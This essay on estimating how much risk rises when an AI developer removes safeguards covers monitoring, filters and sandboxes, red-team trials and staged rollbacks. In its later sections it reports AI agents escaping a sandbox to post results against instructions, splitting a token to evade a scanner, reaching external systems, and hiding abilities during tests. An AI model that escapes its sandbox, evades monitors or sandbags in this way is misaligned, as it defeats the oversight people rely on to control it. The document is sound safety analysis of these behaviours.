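A preprint from June 2026 gives enough numbers to estimate the effect of removing a safeguard. It estimates a probability of about 12.8% that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its model includes six threats, such as deceptive AI systems and malicious misuse, each with a starting probability and two or three barriers. The model multiplies each threat's starting probability by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adds the six results.

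Access control, which means vetting and licensing the people who build or use advanced AI, is one of two barriers against misuse. The other is international governance. Misuse has a starting probability of 0.10, access control fails with probability 0.45, and governance fails with probability 0.55. Misuse therefore contributes

0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.025

The other five threats contribute 0.100, and before rounding the total is 0.124. (The preprint's 12.8% comes from a simulation and is a little higher because some of the input ranges extend further upwards than downwards.)

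The preprint's sensitivity chart shows how much the total changes when one group of inputs changes. The access control inputs have the smallest effect, about 4% in either direction. A reader could easily take this as evidence that access control is nearly worthless.

But the chart varies the failure probability of access control only from 0.35 to 0.55. Removing access control sets this probability to 1, so misuse contributes 0.10 × 1 × 0.55 = 0.055. The total rises from 0.124 to 0.155, an increase of about 24%.

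Both percentages are correct. Risk changes linearly with the failure probability, so raising that probability from 0.45 to 1 changes risk 5.5 times as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.55. The chart shows the effect of a small error in the estimate for an existing barrier, so it doesn't show the effect of removing that barrier.

The same calculation works for the other barriers. The last column below uses the central values in the preprint's own table.

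| Barriers | Change in the sensitivity chart | Increase after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and licensing | About 4% | 24% |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 5–6% | 27% |
| International governance | 5–6% | 29% |
| Techniques for keeping AI aligned as it becomes more capable | About 10.5% | 57% |
| Limits on computing power and model size | Not included | 70% |

The chart omits the barrier with the largest effect, which is limits on computing power and model size. These limits act against three of the six threats, so an analyst modeling their removal has to set their failure probability to 1 for all three.

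None of these figures should guide a real decision. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its inputs are inferred from books, reports and surveys, often with a note that the source contains no direct figure. For access control, the notes cite a claim that such controls prevent about 45% of proliferation, but the model uses 0.45 as the probability that they fail. If the claim is right, the failure probability should be 0.55. The total would then be 0.130 with access control and still 0.155 without it, so removing it would increase the risk by 19%.

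The preprint's 90% interval, from 11.3% to 14.4%, is also much too narrow. The simulation draws each input independently, so an error in one tends to cancel an error in another. Moving all six starting probabilities together to the ends of their ranges gives results from 8.2% to 17.9%. The real errors may well be correlated, since someone who is too pessimistic about deceptive AI is likely to be too pessimistic about power-seeking AI.

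### Testing with and without the safeguard

An ablation test compares the same AI system with and without one safeguard. To test the output filter, for example, a developer could give two groups of testers the same model, tasks and time, and switch the filter off for one group. The developer should assign the testers at random, because otherwise the more skilled ones might end up in the same group.

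This is better evidence of how well the filter works than an expert's guess, but the developer still needs a risk model to estimate the number of real attempts and the chance that a successful one ends in catastrophe.

Even the steps that testers can observe may happen too rarely to measure well. In the running example, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three safeguards, compared with one in 200 without monitoring. If testers make 1,000 attempts each way, about one should succeed with monitoring and five without it. In about one such test in 15, at least as many attempts would succeed with monitoring as without it, just by chance. The developer can learn more by starting with attempts that have already got past refusal training and the filter, and measuring the share that monitoring stops.

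Isolation from the internet is harder to test because the AI system itself rarely misbehaves. In the example, the system starts on a dangerous course of action once in 10 years, so an ordinary test would almost certainly find nothing, with or without isolation. Testers can create situations that provoke such behaviour, but they won't know how often those situations arise in normal use.

A system may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. It would then appear harmless both with and without isolation, and the measured difference would be zero even if isolation were essential. Wisakanto and colleagues note that red teams have more trouble with models that can detect tests and adapt to them. Murray and colleagues warn that if a model deliberately hides its abilities, every risk model that relies on its test results will underestimate the risk.

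Clymer and colleagues consider this less of a problem for safeguards against misuse. A model would need a reason to help novices cause harm, and models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The second argument is based on 2025 models, so a developer has to check it again for each new model.

Testers also differ from real attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people who are more capable than the expected attackers, giving them at least equal resources, and paying them well for success. But testers can't break the law, so experts have to adjust the results to account for illegal methods that attackers could use, such as some ways of getting around identity checks.

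Weak testers can make removing a safeguard look safer than it is. If they can't get past refusal training, switching off the filter behind it won't change their results, but it could greatly help a better attacker. Training the remaining safeguards on the testers' attacks causes a similar error, because those safeguards will then do better in the test than against a new attacker.

### Tests with only the safeguard switched off

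An ablation test needs results both with and without the safeguard, but a developer may have only the results without it. In an invented example, testers switch off a new model's cyber classifiers, which are meant to catch dangerous hacking. The model then attacks computers outside its task in 30% of runs in a simulated network, compared with 5% for an older model also tested without classifiers.

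These figures compare two models, so they don't show how much the classifiers help. Measuring that would take matching runs of the new model with the classifiers on. Without them, the attack succeeded in 30% of runs, so the classifiers could reduce the success rate on this task by anywhere from zero percentage points, if the attack succeeded just as often with them on, to 30, if it never succeeded.

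A run without the safeguard shows a developer how the system behaves after the removal. If that behavior is unacceptable, the developer can reject the removal without a matching run that includes the safeguard. The developer needs the second run to calculate the increase in risk or to find out whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

### What researchers still disagree about

In a September 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and found no consensus on how to model AI risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Two of the paper's co-authors, Malcolm Murray and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, build AI risk models themselves.

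The paper sorts the open questions into five areas but doesn't answer them. The areas are the structure of a risk model, how much it should cover, how to combine evidence with expert judgement, how to check the results, and who should be responsible for the models.

The estimated effect of removing a safeguard may be easier to check than an estimate of total risk. Murray and colleagues hope to record predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out parts of a cyberattack. Similarly, before running an ablation test, a developer could record how many attempts it expects will get past the remaining safeguards. A badly wrong prediction would be a good reason to distrust the rest of the calculation, though a correct one would support only the steps that the test covered.

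The disagreement is sharpest over loss of control. The June preprint covers this risk because the literature contained enough probabilities to build a model. But those probabilities are mostly opinions, and the preprint cites ranges as different as 5–14% and 10–80%. Murray and colleagues believe their method will also work for this risk, though they note that it has no non-AI baseline. SaferAI has since said it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

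Others go further and think that nobody can yet quantify loss of control. Analysts studying cyberattacks can at least count attackers, examine past incidents and divide an attack into known stages. For loss of control, they would have to estimate how often a future system will act against its developer's wishes, in ways the developer may not have thought of. The running example assumed a rate of once in 10 years, which no record or test could confirm.

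The increase in risk from removing isolation is proportional to how often the system would do something that only isolation stops. The sceptics are right that nobody knows this frequency to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a thousand. A developer that wants to remove isolation therefore needs an argument that holds whatever the frequency is, as the NRC had for hydrogen recombiners. For example, the developer might show that the computers running the system have no physical network connection, so a software block on internet access adds no protection.

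## How attackers, staff and AI systems respond to a removal

When the developer in the running example drops account monitoring, the risk model changes only monitoring's failure probability and keeps attempts at 10 a year. But monitoring may have deterred some people from trying. If attempts rise to 30 a year without it, misuse causes 30 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0015 catastrophes a year. That is an increase of 0.0014 over the baseline, compared with 0.0004 if attempts stay at 10.

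A much smaller response could still change the decision. If the developer accepts an increase of at most 0.0005 a year, the removal stays below that limit with 10 attempts a year and reaches it with 12.

### Why a removal attracts attackers

Without monitoring, an attempt is five times as likely to get past the safeguards, and the attacker is less likely to be caught. This may lead some people to try who otherwise would not.

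Attackers can also come from other companies' systems. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that safeguards vary so much between companies that terrorists stopped by one model could try others. Because these attackers aren't new, the risk to the world rises by less than the risk from the developer's own system. The difference may be small, though, because attackers who move to a system that has become easier to misuse have a better chance of success there. If the 20 newcomers previously faced the same three safeguards elsewhere, they would have caused 0.0002 catastrophes a year there, so the worldwide increase is still 0.0012.

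Removing monitoring may also make the original 10 attackers more successful, because monitoring closes the accounts of people who keep probing. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives figures for prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around safeguards. Attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time against models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent, each would have worked about 7% of the time, so limiting tries can greatly reduce attackers' success. If refusal training and the filter both fail twice as often against people who can keep trying, removing monitoring adds 0.0019 a year even with no new attackers.

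Redirection also affects proposals to narrow a safeguard. Applying the output filter to only 80% of attempts adds 0.00038 a year, assuming attackers don't know which 20% is uncovered. If they all find the uncovered part, narrowing the filter adds 0.0019 a year, the same as removing it.

If a developer removes monitoring secretly, the deterrent can last for a while, since people hold back as long as they believe someone is watching. But attackers can discover the change by testing the system. A short trial without monitoring is also poor evidence about deterrence, because attempts may stay at 10 a year only until people notice the change.

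### Terrorists as random events

The misuse path multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and causes a catastrophe. US agencies used a similar formula to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised it for ignoring correlations between the three factors. The AI example has such a correlation, because the threat grows when the developer makes the system more vulnerable. Cox also argued that analysts can get ambiguous or mistaken estimates if they assign probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions without modelling how the opponent pursues its goals.

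In the same year, the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, reviewed a Department of Homeland Security model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack. The model was an event tree with 17 stages, including the choice of target, the choice of agent and the chance of interception. The council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* explains that the model represented every decision by a terrorist or a defender as a random event, with probabilities supplied by experts. The department had taken its method from nuclear risk assessment, and the reviewers traced it back to the *Reactor Safety Study*.

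The National Research Council called it a "fundamental problem" that the model represented terrorists' decisions only as random variables. Random variables suit natural disasters, but terrorists observe defences and look for weak points. The analysis should therefore produce the probability that an attacker chooses a particular course, rather than take it as an input. The reviewers also thought that every assumption in the model would change after a first attack. They advised the department not to base decisions on the model until it had corrected these problems and the plain mathematical errors.

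Ezell and colleagues defended the standard method by arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, in terrorism as in engineering. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the attacker may act on information the analyst doesn't have.

In one example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan and reduce its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget and reduce each plan's death toll to 200,000. A defender using a standard analysis would expect plan B and defend only against that.

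Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to plan A. The expected number of lives saved is:

- defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000;
- splitting the budget: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The experts' probabilities were right, but the recommendation was wrong because the analysis left out what the attacker could learn. Someone attacking an AI system can learn a lot just by opening an account and seeing what gets through.

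Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat because they give up on plans that would fail, but their own numbers don't support this. An attacker who can research both plans goes ahead only 72% of the time but always succeeds when they do. That gives an overall success rate of 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who can research neither plan and always goes ahead.

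### Modelling the attacker's choice

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes three alternatives. The first is a decision tree in which the attacker picks the most damaging option at each step. The second is a three-stage optimisation in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses the worst attack, and the defender then limits the damage. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide.

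These methods let the number or kind of attacks change with the defences, but they make strong assumptions about attackers. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes two common criticisms of game theory. The first is that it usually assumes common knowledge, meaning each side knows the other's goals and options and knows that the other knows its own. The second is that its solutions tend to be too conservative. For example, a developer that assumed every attacker would find the best possible attack might never remove a safeguard.

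*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines risk analysis with game theory. The analyst takes one side's point of view and puts probability distributions on the opponent's goals, resources and beliefs. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020), this produces a distribution over what the opponent will do, without assuming that the sides have common knowledge or that anyone reasons perfectly.

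A developer could apply a simple version to monitoring. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that attempts stay at 10 a year after the removal, a 30% chance they rise to 20, and a 20% chance they rise to 60. The average is 23 attempts a year, and the expected increase in risk is about 0.0011 a year. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case when the probabilities are unknown. A developer following that advice would use 60 attempts, which gives an increase of 0.0029 a year.

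Both figures still depend on guesses about attackers. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) adds that full models of this kind need a lot of computing and a lot of expert judgement about the opponent's preferences. But the developer's original figure of 0.0004 also depends on the guess that nobody will react, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate of how many will.

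Red teams can help improve the estimate. The National Research Council recommends having people play the attackers as a fairly cheap way to learn what decision-makers have overlooked. It also notes that these exercises don't show how to divide a budget between defences. Before removing monitoring, a developer could ask its red team what they would try differently without it.

### Safeguards that relied on the removed one

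Removing one safeguard may also weaken the others. If the monitoring team relies on the output filter's alerts, removing the filter might make monitoring fail half the time instead of one time in five. The removal would then add 0.0049 catastrophes a year instead of 0.0019.

Some of these links are easy to miss because they exist only in people's habits. Engineers may have let refusal training be lenient on borderline questions because they knew the filter would check the answers. To find them, the analyst has to ask the staff who run each remaining safeguard what they would have done differently if the removed one had never existed.

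Staff practices also change gradually. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies an imaginary AI laboratory whose staff use AI agents to write code. It reconstructs the laboratory's controls from public documents and looks for ways the laboratory could lose control of the agents. One of its three methods examines how a system in which every control works as designed can still deteriorate through ordinary variations in people's work.

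The main pattern they found is "correlated control drift". The same policies govern the developers, the agents, the code reviewers and the monitors. Over months, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the amount of code grows while the number of reviewers doesn't. Each change is reasonable by itself, but they all weaken control and come from the same pressures, such as productivity and fatigue from false alarms. Safeguards that once caught each other's mistakes gradually start to miss the same problems. A developer can therefore end up with a common-cause failure that didn't exist when it approved a removal.

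Independence can also weaken within a single review. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a human reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code, and so tends to confirm that explanation. People also judge the agent's later work against tests and examples that include its earlier work.

Removing a safeguard makes this drift more harmful. Suppose refusal training's failure probability drifts from 0.1 to 0.15 over a few years and the filter's from 0.05 to 0.08. Misuse would then cause 0.00024 catastrophes a year with monitoring and 0.0012 without it. The removal would therefore add 0.00096 catastrophes a year, more than twice the original 0.0004, although nobody has made another decision about monitoring.

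It may also be hard to find someone who can reverse the decision. Carlucci and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with other company documents and the relevant laws. They found a named authority that could expand a model's internal use, by allowing temporary deployment before a full audit, but none that could reduce it.

These findings come from public documents, and the researchers stress that the missing authority may exist without being public. They haven't confirmed that the drift occurs in practice or estimated its size. Their study is useful for deciding what to ask about a particular laboratory, but it provides no numbers for a risk model.

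### A new model needs a new calculation

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional hazard analysis has worked best for systems that don't learn, adapt or develop new abilities. AI developers regularly replace a model with a more capable one, which can change every number in the calculation.

Suppose the successor's refusal training fails half as often, with probability 0.05, but the model gives much better help to those who get through, so the chance that a successful attempt ends in catastrophe rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Removing monitoring now adds 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.001 a year, two and a half times as much as before, even though the new model is better at refusing. An approval based on the old model's figures therefore can't be relied on for the new one.

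The remaining safeguards may not suit the successor model either. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an agent's behaviour can change overnight when a company upgrades the model, while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. This could happen when a company lets its own staff use a model before testing is finished.

An AI system might also respond to the removal. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their safeguards. A system that behaves well because it knows about a safeguard could stop doing so when the safeguard is removed. In the temporary third path, removing isolation from the internet added 0.002 a year, on the assumption that the system starts a dangerous course of action once every 10 years with or without isolation. If it did so once every two years without isolation, the increase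 would be 0.01 a year. Nobody knows how likely such a reaction is, but the fixed model sets its probability to zero.

### Losing the evidence of a mistake

A developer could correct many of these errors if it noticed them, but some safeguards also provide the information it would need to notice them. Suppose account monitoring detects 80% of all misuse attempts, including those that refusal training stops. It would record about 8 attempts a year at the original rate and about 24 if attempts tripled. The developer would probably notice the increase within a year.

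If the developer removes monitoring and has no other way to count attempts, it can detect a rise in attempts only through the catastrophes they cause. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe from misuse is 99.5% if attempts stay at 10 a year and 98.5% if they rise to 30. These chances are nearly equal, so ten years without a catastrophe would not prove that monitoring was unnecessary.

The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies Leveson's book of the same name to AI, explains that anyone controlling a system must sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. Companies that deploy AI sense what is happening largely through logs. Account monitoring helps them both sense and act, but the risk model counts only the benefit of closing accounts.

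The developer can sometimes stop a filter from blocking answers but keep it recording what it would have blocked. This saves users from delays and wrongly blocked answers, although the developer still pays for the computing power. If dangerous answers are more common than the calculation assumed, the developer can learn this from the records before a catastrophe occurs.

### Removals that lower the risk

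Assuming that nothing else changes can also make a removal look worse than it is. The people who review alerts have limited attention, so removing one safeguard can leave them more for alerts from the others. One of the company documents that Carlucci and colleagues used describes a monitoring system in which people review roughly 30 summaries a week.

Suppose the alerts in the running example come from two sources. Pattern detection flags 95% of dangerous accounts and produces 400 alerts a week. A crude keyword alarm flags only 20% of dangerous accounts and produces another 600. Nearly all the alerts are false. The staff can read 800 of the 1,000, chosen at random, so they read any given alert with probability 0.8. A dangerous account escapes with probability

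(1 − 0.8 × 0.95) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.2

which is the failure probability that the example has used for monitoring all along.

In the fixed model, staff still read 80% of alerts after the developer removes the keyword alarm. Monitoring then fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24, and the annual risk from misuse rises by 0.00002. In reality, the staff can read all 400 remaining alerts, so monitoring fails only 5% of the time and the annual risk falls from 0.0001 to 0.000025 instead of rising.

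Peer review of scientific papers has a similar problem with AI-detection tools. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) argues that people should judge such a safeguard not only by what it detects but also by the human work of checking its results, the mistakes it introduces, and how people change their behaviour in response. Sophisticated users may learn to evade the tool while ordinary users are still falsely flagged.

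This is a good argument for removing some safeguards, but it holds only if the developer keeps the staff whose time is freed. If the developer cuts the team until it can read only 320 alerts a week, the staff will again be reading 80% of them. Monitoring will then fail with probability 0.24, and the removal will have raised the risk.

Testers could also check the claim by creating dangerous-looking accounts and comparing how many the staff find with the keyword alarm on and off. This test would measure the combined effect of fewer alerts and more careful reading, which the fixed model can't measure.

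An alarm's failure to catch a real attacker so far is only weak evidence that it is useless. In the example, an attempt gets past both refusal training and the filter only once in 20 years, so even a perfect alarm for such attempts would probably catch nobody in its first decade. If staff delete every alarm that has never caught an attacker, they will probably delete useful ones like this.

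## Deciding on a removal step by step

The developer in the running example wants to drop account monitoring. A proposal like this can go through nine steps:

1. State the exact change and the reason for it.
2. List everything the safeguard does, including what the risk model leaves out.
3. Calculate the risk increase.
4. Recalculate it together with earlier and planned removals.
5. Find the assumption that would most easily reverse the decision.
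6. Ask what evidence there is for that assumption.
7. Check what would still stand between a single failure and a catastrophe.
8. Compare cheaper or milder changes.
9. Decide, make the change in stages, monitor it, and fix in advance what would trigger a rollback.

The developer needs to set a limit on the increase before step 3, because otherwise someone will be tempted to choose one that fits the result. This example uses 0.001 a year, which is twice the limit in the earlier examples and 100 times the largest increase in core damage frequency that the NRC would normally consider under Regulatory Guide 1.174. This limit keeps the arithmetic simple and isn't a recommendation.

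### What monitoring costs and what it does

Suppose a developer proposes to stop all account monitoring permanently, which would save $5 million a year and spare 2,000 innocent customers from account suspension. Real developers have similar reasons to cut monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

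Writing down the reason for the removal is useful because it may point to a smaller change. If the wrongful suspensions are the main complaint, a second employee could check each account before anyone suspends it.

Account monitoring does at least five things:

- It closes the accounts of attackers who have got past refusal training and the filter.
- It deters some people from trying, and limits how often the others can try.
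- It shows the developer how many attempts there are.
- It finds new methods of attack. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic described a monitoring system that could detect new jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and supply data for updating its filters.
- It sees patterns that no single message reveals.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a scanner blocked an AI agent because it had included an authentication token in its code. The agent then split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when the code ran. A check on individual actions can miss such a plan, but a monitor that follows the whole sequence might catch it.

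The risk model includes only the first function. The developer should add each of the other functions to the model, find another way to perform it, or record a decision to accept its loss.

### The increase alone and with other changes

Removing monitoring adds 0.0004 catastrophes a year, bringing the total to 0.0009. When the simulation allowed for uncertain inputs, the average increase was about 0.00075. Both increases are below the limit, though the second is only slightly below it.

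For step 4, suppose the developer has made no earlier changes but is planning two others. A cheaper filter would fail with probability 0.08 instead of 0.05, and more lenient refusal training would fail with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1. Each made alone, the filter change would add 0.00006 a year and the training change 0.00005. Adding these figures to the 0.0004 for monitoring gives 0.00051, about half the limit.

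With all three changes in place, misuse would cause 10 × 0.15 × 0.08 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0012 catastrophes a year, an increase of 0.0011, which is over the limit. The developer can't make all three changes, so in this example it shelves the other two and continues with monitoring.

### The assumption that would reverse the decision

The increase can grow by a factor of 2.5 before it reaches the limit. From this, the analyst can calculate each assumption's break-even value, where the removal would fail if everything else were right.

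| Assumption | Value in the model | Value at which removal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year after the removal | 10 | 22 |
| Failure probability of refusal training | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Failure probability of the filter | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Chance that a successful attempt ends in catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Share of attempts using a method that defeats both refusal training and the filter | 0 | about 0.75% |

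The last value takes a little more work. If a share s of attempts uses such a method, the proportion that gets past both safeguards is s + (1 − s) × 0.005, where 0.005 is the chance of getting past both by coincidence. Removing monitoring then adds

10 × (proportion past both) × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.08 × (proportion past both)

This reaches 0.001 when 1.25% of attempts get past both. Coincidence accounts for 0.5%, which leaves about 0.75% for the shared method.

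This assumption deserves the most attention, because the model simply sets the share to zero, and a small share is enough to exceed the limit. In the earlier example, a 2% share gives an increase of 0.0020, twice the limit.

Smaller errors can also combine. If attempts rise to 15 a year after the removal and 0.3% of them use a shared method, the increase is slightly over 0.001, but with either change alone, it would be below 0.0007.

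### How many trials would be enough

The developer can test for a shared method by having a red team attack refusal training and the filter together. Suppose the red team makes n independent attempts and none uses a method that defeats both. How large could the true share s still be?

The chance of finding no such case in n attempts is (1 − s)ⁿ. Analysts commonly exclude any value of s for which this chance is below 5%. Taking logarithms, the boundary is where n × ln(1 − s) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small s, ln(1 − s) is almost exactly −s, so

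s = 3 / n

By the rule of three, the developer can exclude a share above 3% with 95% confidence after 100 clean trials, and a share above 0.3% after 1,000. To exclude a share above 0.75%, it needs 3 / 0.0075 = 400 clean trials.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the removal is safe. If the true share were 0.75%, about one in 20 sets of 400 trials would still come out clean. At that share, a developer that ran ten sets and reported only the best would have about a 40% chance of getting a clean one, so a reviewer should ask to see every set.

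About two of the 400 attempts should get past both safeguards by coincidence, and the testers have to tell these apart from attempts that succeed through a shared method. They could repeat each successful attempt, since a shared method should keep working and a lucky attempt usually won't.

A simpler method is to count every attempt that gets past both safeguards, whatever the reason, and compare the proportion with 1.25%. If none of 240 attempts succeeds, that is enough to exclude a rate of 1.25%. But if the safeguards fail independently, the true rate is 0.5%, and all 240 attempts would fail only 30% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the developer can allow up to six successes and still exclude 1.25%. A system whose safeguards fail independently would pass this larger test about three times in four.

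A thousand attempts is a lot of work for human testers, but software can make many of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that attacks the company's own safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. The goal was to match the combined results of the bounty participants, and Anthropic considers this goal met.

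### Why the trials may mislead

The rule of three requires independent trials. A program that tries 400 variations of one trick has made something closer to a single trial, and people have favourite methods too. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials by each tester, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials by the same tester. If 20 people make 20 attempts each and the correlation is only 0.1, the 400 trials provide about as much information as 138 independent ones. A clean result then excludes only shares above 2.2%, nearly three times the break-even value.

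The trials also have to resemble real attempts, but red teams differ from real attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that test conditions never perfectly match actual use.

A less obvious problem is that attackers tell each other what works. Suppose someone publishes a method that defeats both refusal training and the filter, and every attacker uses it until the developer closes the gap. The share is then 100% while the gap is open. Because 0.75% of a year is less than three days, one three-day gap a year would use up the whole yearly limit, even if attackers made no special effort to strike during those days.

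No number of clean trials before the removal can rule out a new way around the remaining safeguards, because the method may not exist yet. The developer would need evidence of how quickly it finds and closes such gaps. Monitoring is one of the ways it finds them, so removing monitoring would make that evidence out of date.

### What is left after one failure

Step 7 doesn't depend on any of these probabilities. If an attacker has a method that defeats both refusal training and the filter, monitoring still stops the attempt four times in five. Without monitoring, only the attacker's own difficulties can stop it. The 0.01 in the model represents those difficulties, and the developer doesn't control them.

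A single method discovered by one attacker would then defeat every safeguard on the misuse path. The developer should therefore reject the full removal, even after 400 clean trials, unless it adds a safeguard that the same method is unlikely to defeat.

### Cheaper changes than removal

The developer still has a legitimate complaint about the cost. The table compares the removal with three milder changes, using invented savings.

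| Change | Monitoring's failure probability | Saving per year | Increase if failures are independent | Increase if 2% of attempts defeat both other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove monitoring | 1 | $5 million | 0.0004 | 0.0020 |
| Replace it with a cheaper automated monitor | 0.3 | $3.5 million | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |
| Monitor only the more dangerous subjects | 0.28 | $3 million | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
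| Exempt vetted customers | 0.216 | $1 million | 0.000008 | 0.00004 |

If the dangerous subjects cover 90% of attempts, as in the third row, the failure probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The last row is for a case where 2% of attempts come from vetted customers. Anthropic's 2024 plans included an arrangement like this, in which checking a partner's trustworthiness and purpose would compensate for adjusted safeguards.

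All three milder changes stay below the limit in both columns. Monitoring only the dangerous subjects saves $3 million. Full removal would save another $2 million but add nine times as much risk, or about one extra catastrophe for every $5.6 billion saved. If 2% of attempts defeat both other safeguards, the rate would be one for every $1.1 billion. The developer would keep the savings, while other people would suffer most of the harm.

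The automated monitor looks slightly better value than the narrower scope, but it is a new product without a track record, and it may share weaknesses with the filter. With the narrower scope, attackers may learn to disguise their subject, and if all of them did, the increase would be as large as after a full removal. A developer that chooses the narrower scope therefore has to be able to detect this and return to the original scope.

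### A staged change at OpenAI

OpenAI's account from July 2026 describes a change made in this way, although the company was restoring access to a model rather than withdrawing a safeguard. A few employees had been using a model that could work on its own for long periods. In one test, they told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to isolate it, found one, and posted the results on GitHub.

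After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

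The example is a good one because few people had access, OpenAI could withdraw that access, and the company tested the new safeguards before relying on them. The evidence was weaker than the procedure because OpenAI had designed the safeguards to catch the kind of incidents it replayed, which therefore provide little evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also graded the remaining incidents itself. One of them was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine if it hadn't timed out.

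A few weeks without incidents in one setting don't show that the removal is safe in others. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

Staging has a more general drawback. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. A staged removal has the same problem, because the first people to lose protection are part of an experiment without knowing it. The first stage should therefore add no risk, if possible.

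### Stages and triggers for the example

In the first stage, which lasts three months, the staff apply the narrower scope only on paper and still read every alert, so this stage saves no money. Monitoring would detect only about two real attempts in that time, too few to show whether the narrower scope covers 90% of attempts. The red team therefore opens 100 accounts and behaves like attackers, including those who disguise their subject. The developer moves to the next stage only if at least 85 of these accounts fall within the narrower scope.

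In the second stage, the staff read only a random quarter of the alerts outside the scope. If one attempt a year falls outside the scope, they will catch it with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If all ten attackers have moved outside the scope, the staff will catch two a year on average, with an 86% chance of catching at least one within a year. The developer can therefore treat a single confirmed attacker in the sample as a reason to restore full monitoring. It would do so unnecessarily in about 18% of years, which is acceptable if full monitoring is easy to restore.

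The developer writes down all its triggers before the second stage begins:

- the staff confirm one attacker in the sample;
- anyone finds a method that defeats both refusal training and the filter;
- more than 1% of attempts in the regular joint tests get past both;
- the developer replaces the AI model or changes either of the other safeguards.

Each trigger restores full monitoring immediately, and anyone who wants to return to the narrower scope has to make the case again. A named person should have the authority to order the rollback without a meeting.

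The developer also has to keep enough trained staff to read all the alerts again. If it has dismissed those staff, it can't reverse the removal and can only suspend the service, which it can do quickly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a mechanism at OpenAI that stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. A developer can only use such a switch if it notices that something is wrong, so the sample of alerts matters more than the speed of the switch.

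### Who sets the limit and who checks

The team that pays for monitoring shouldn't set the limit, because a higher limit saves it money. A regulator sets the limit for reactors, but AI developers mostly set their own. Under Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

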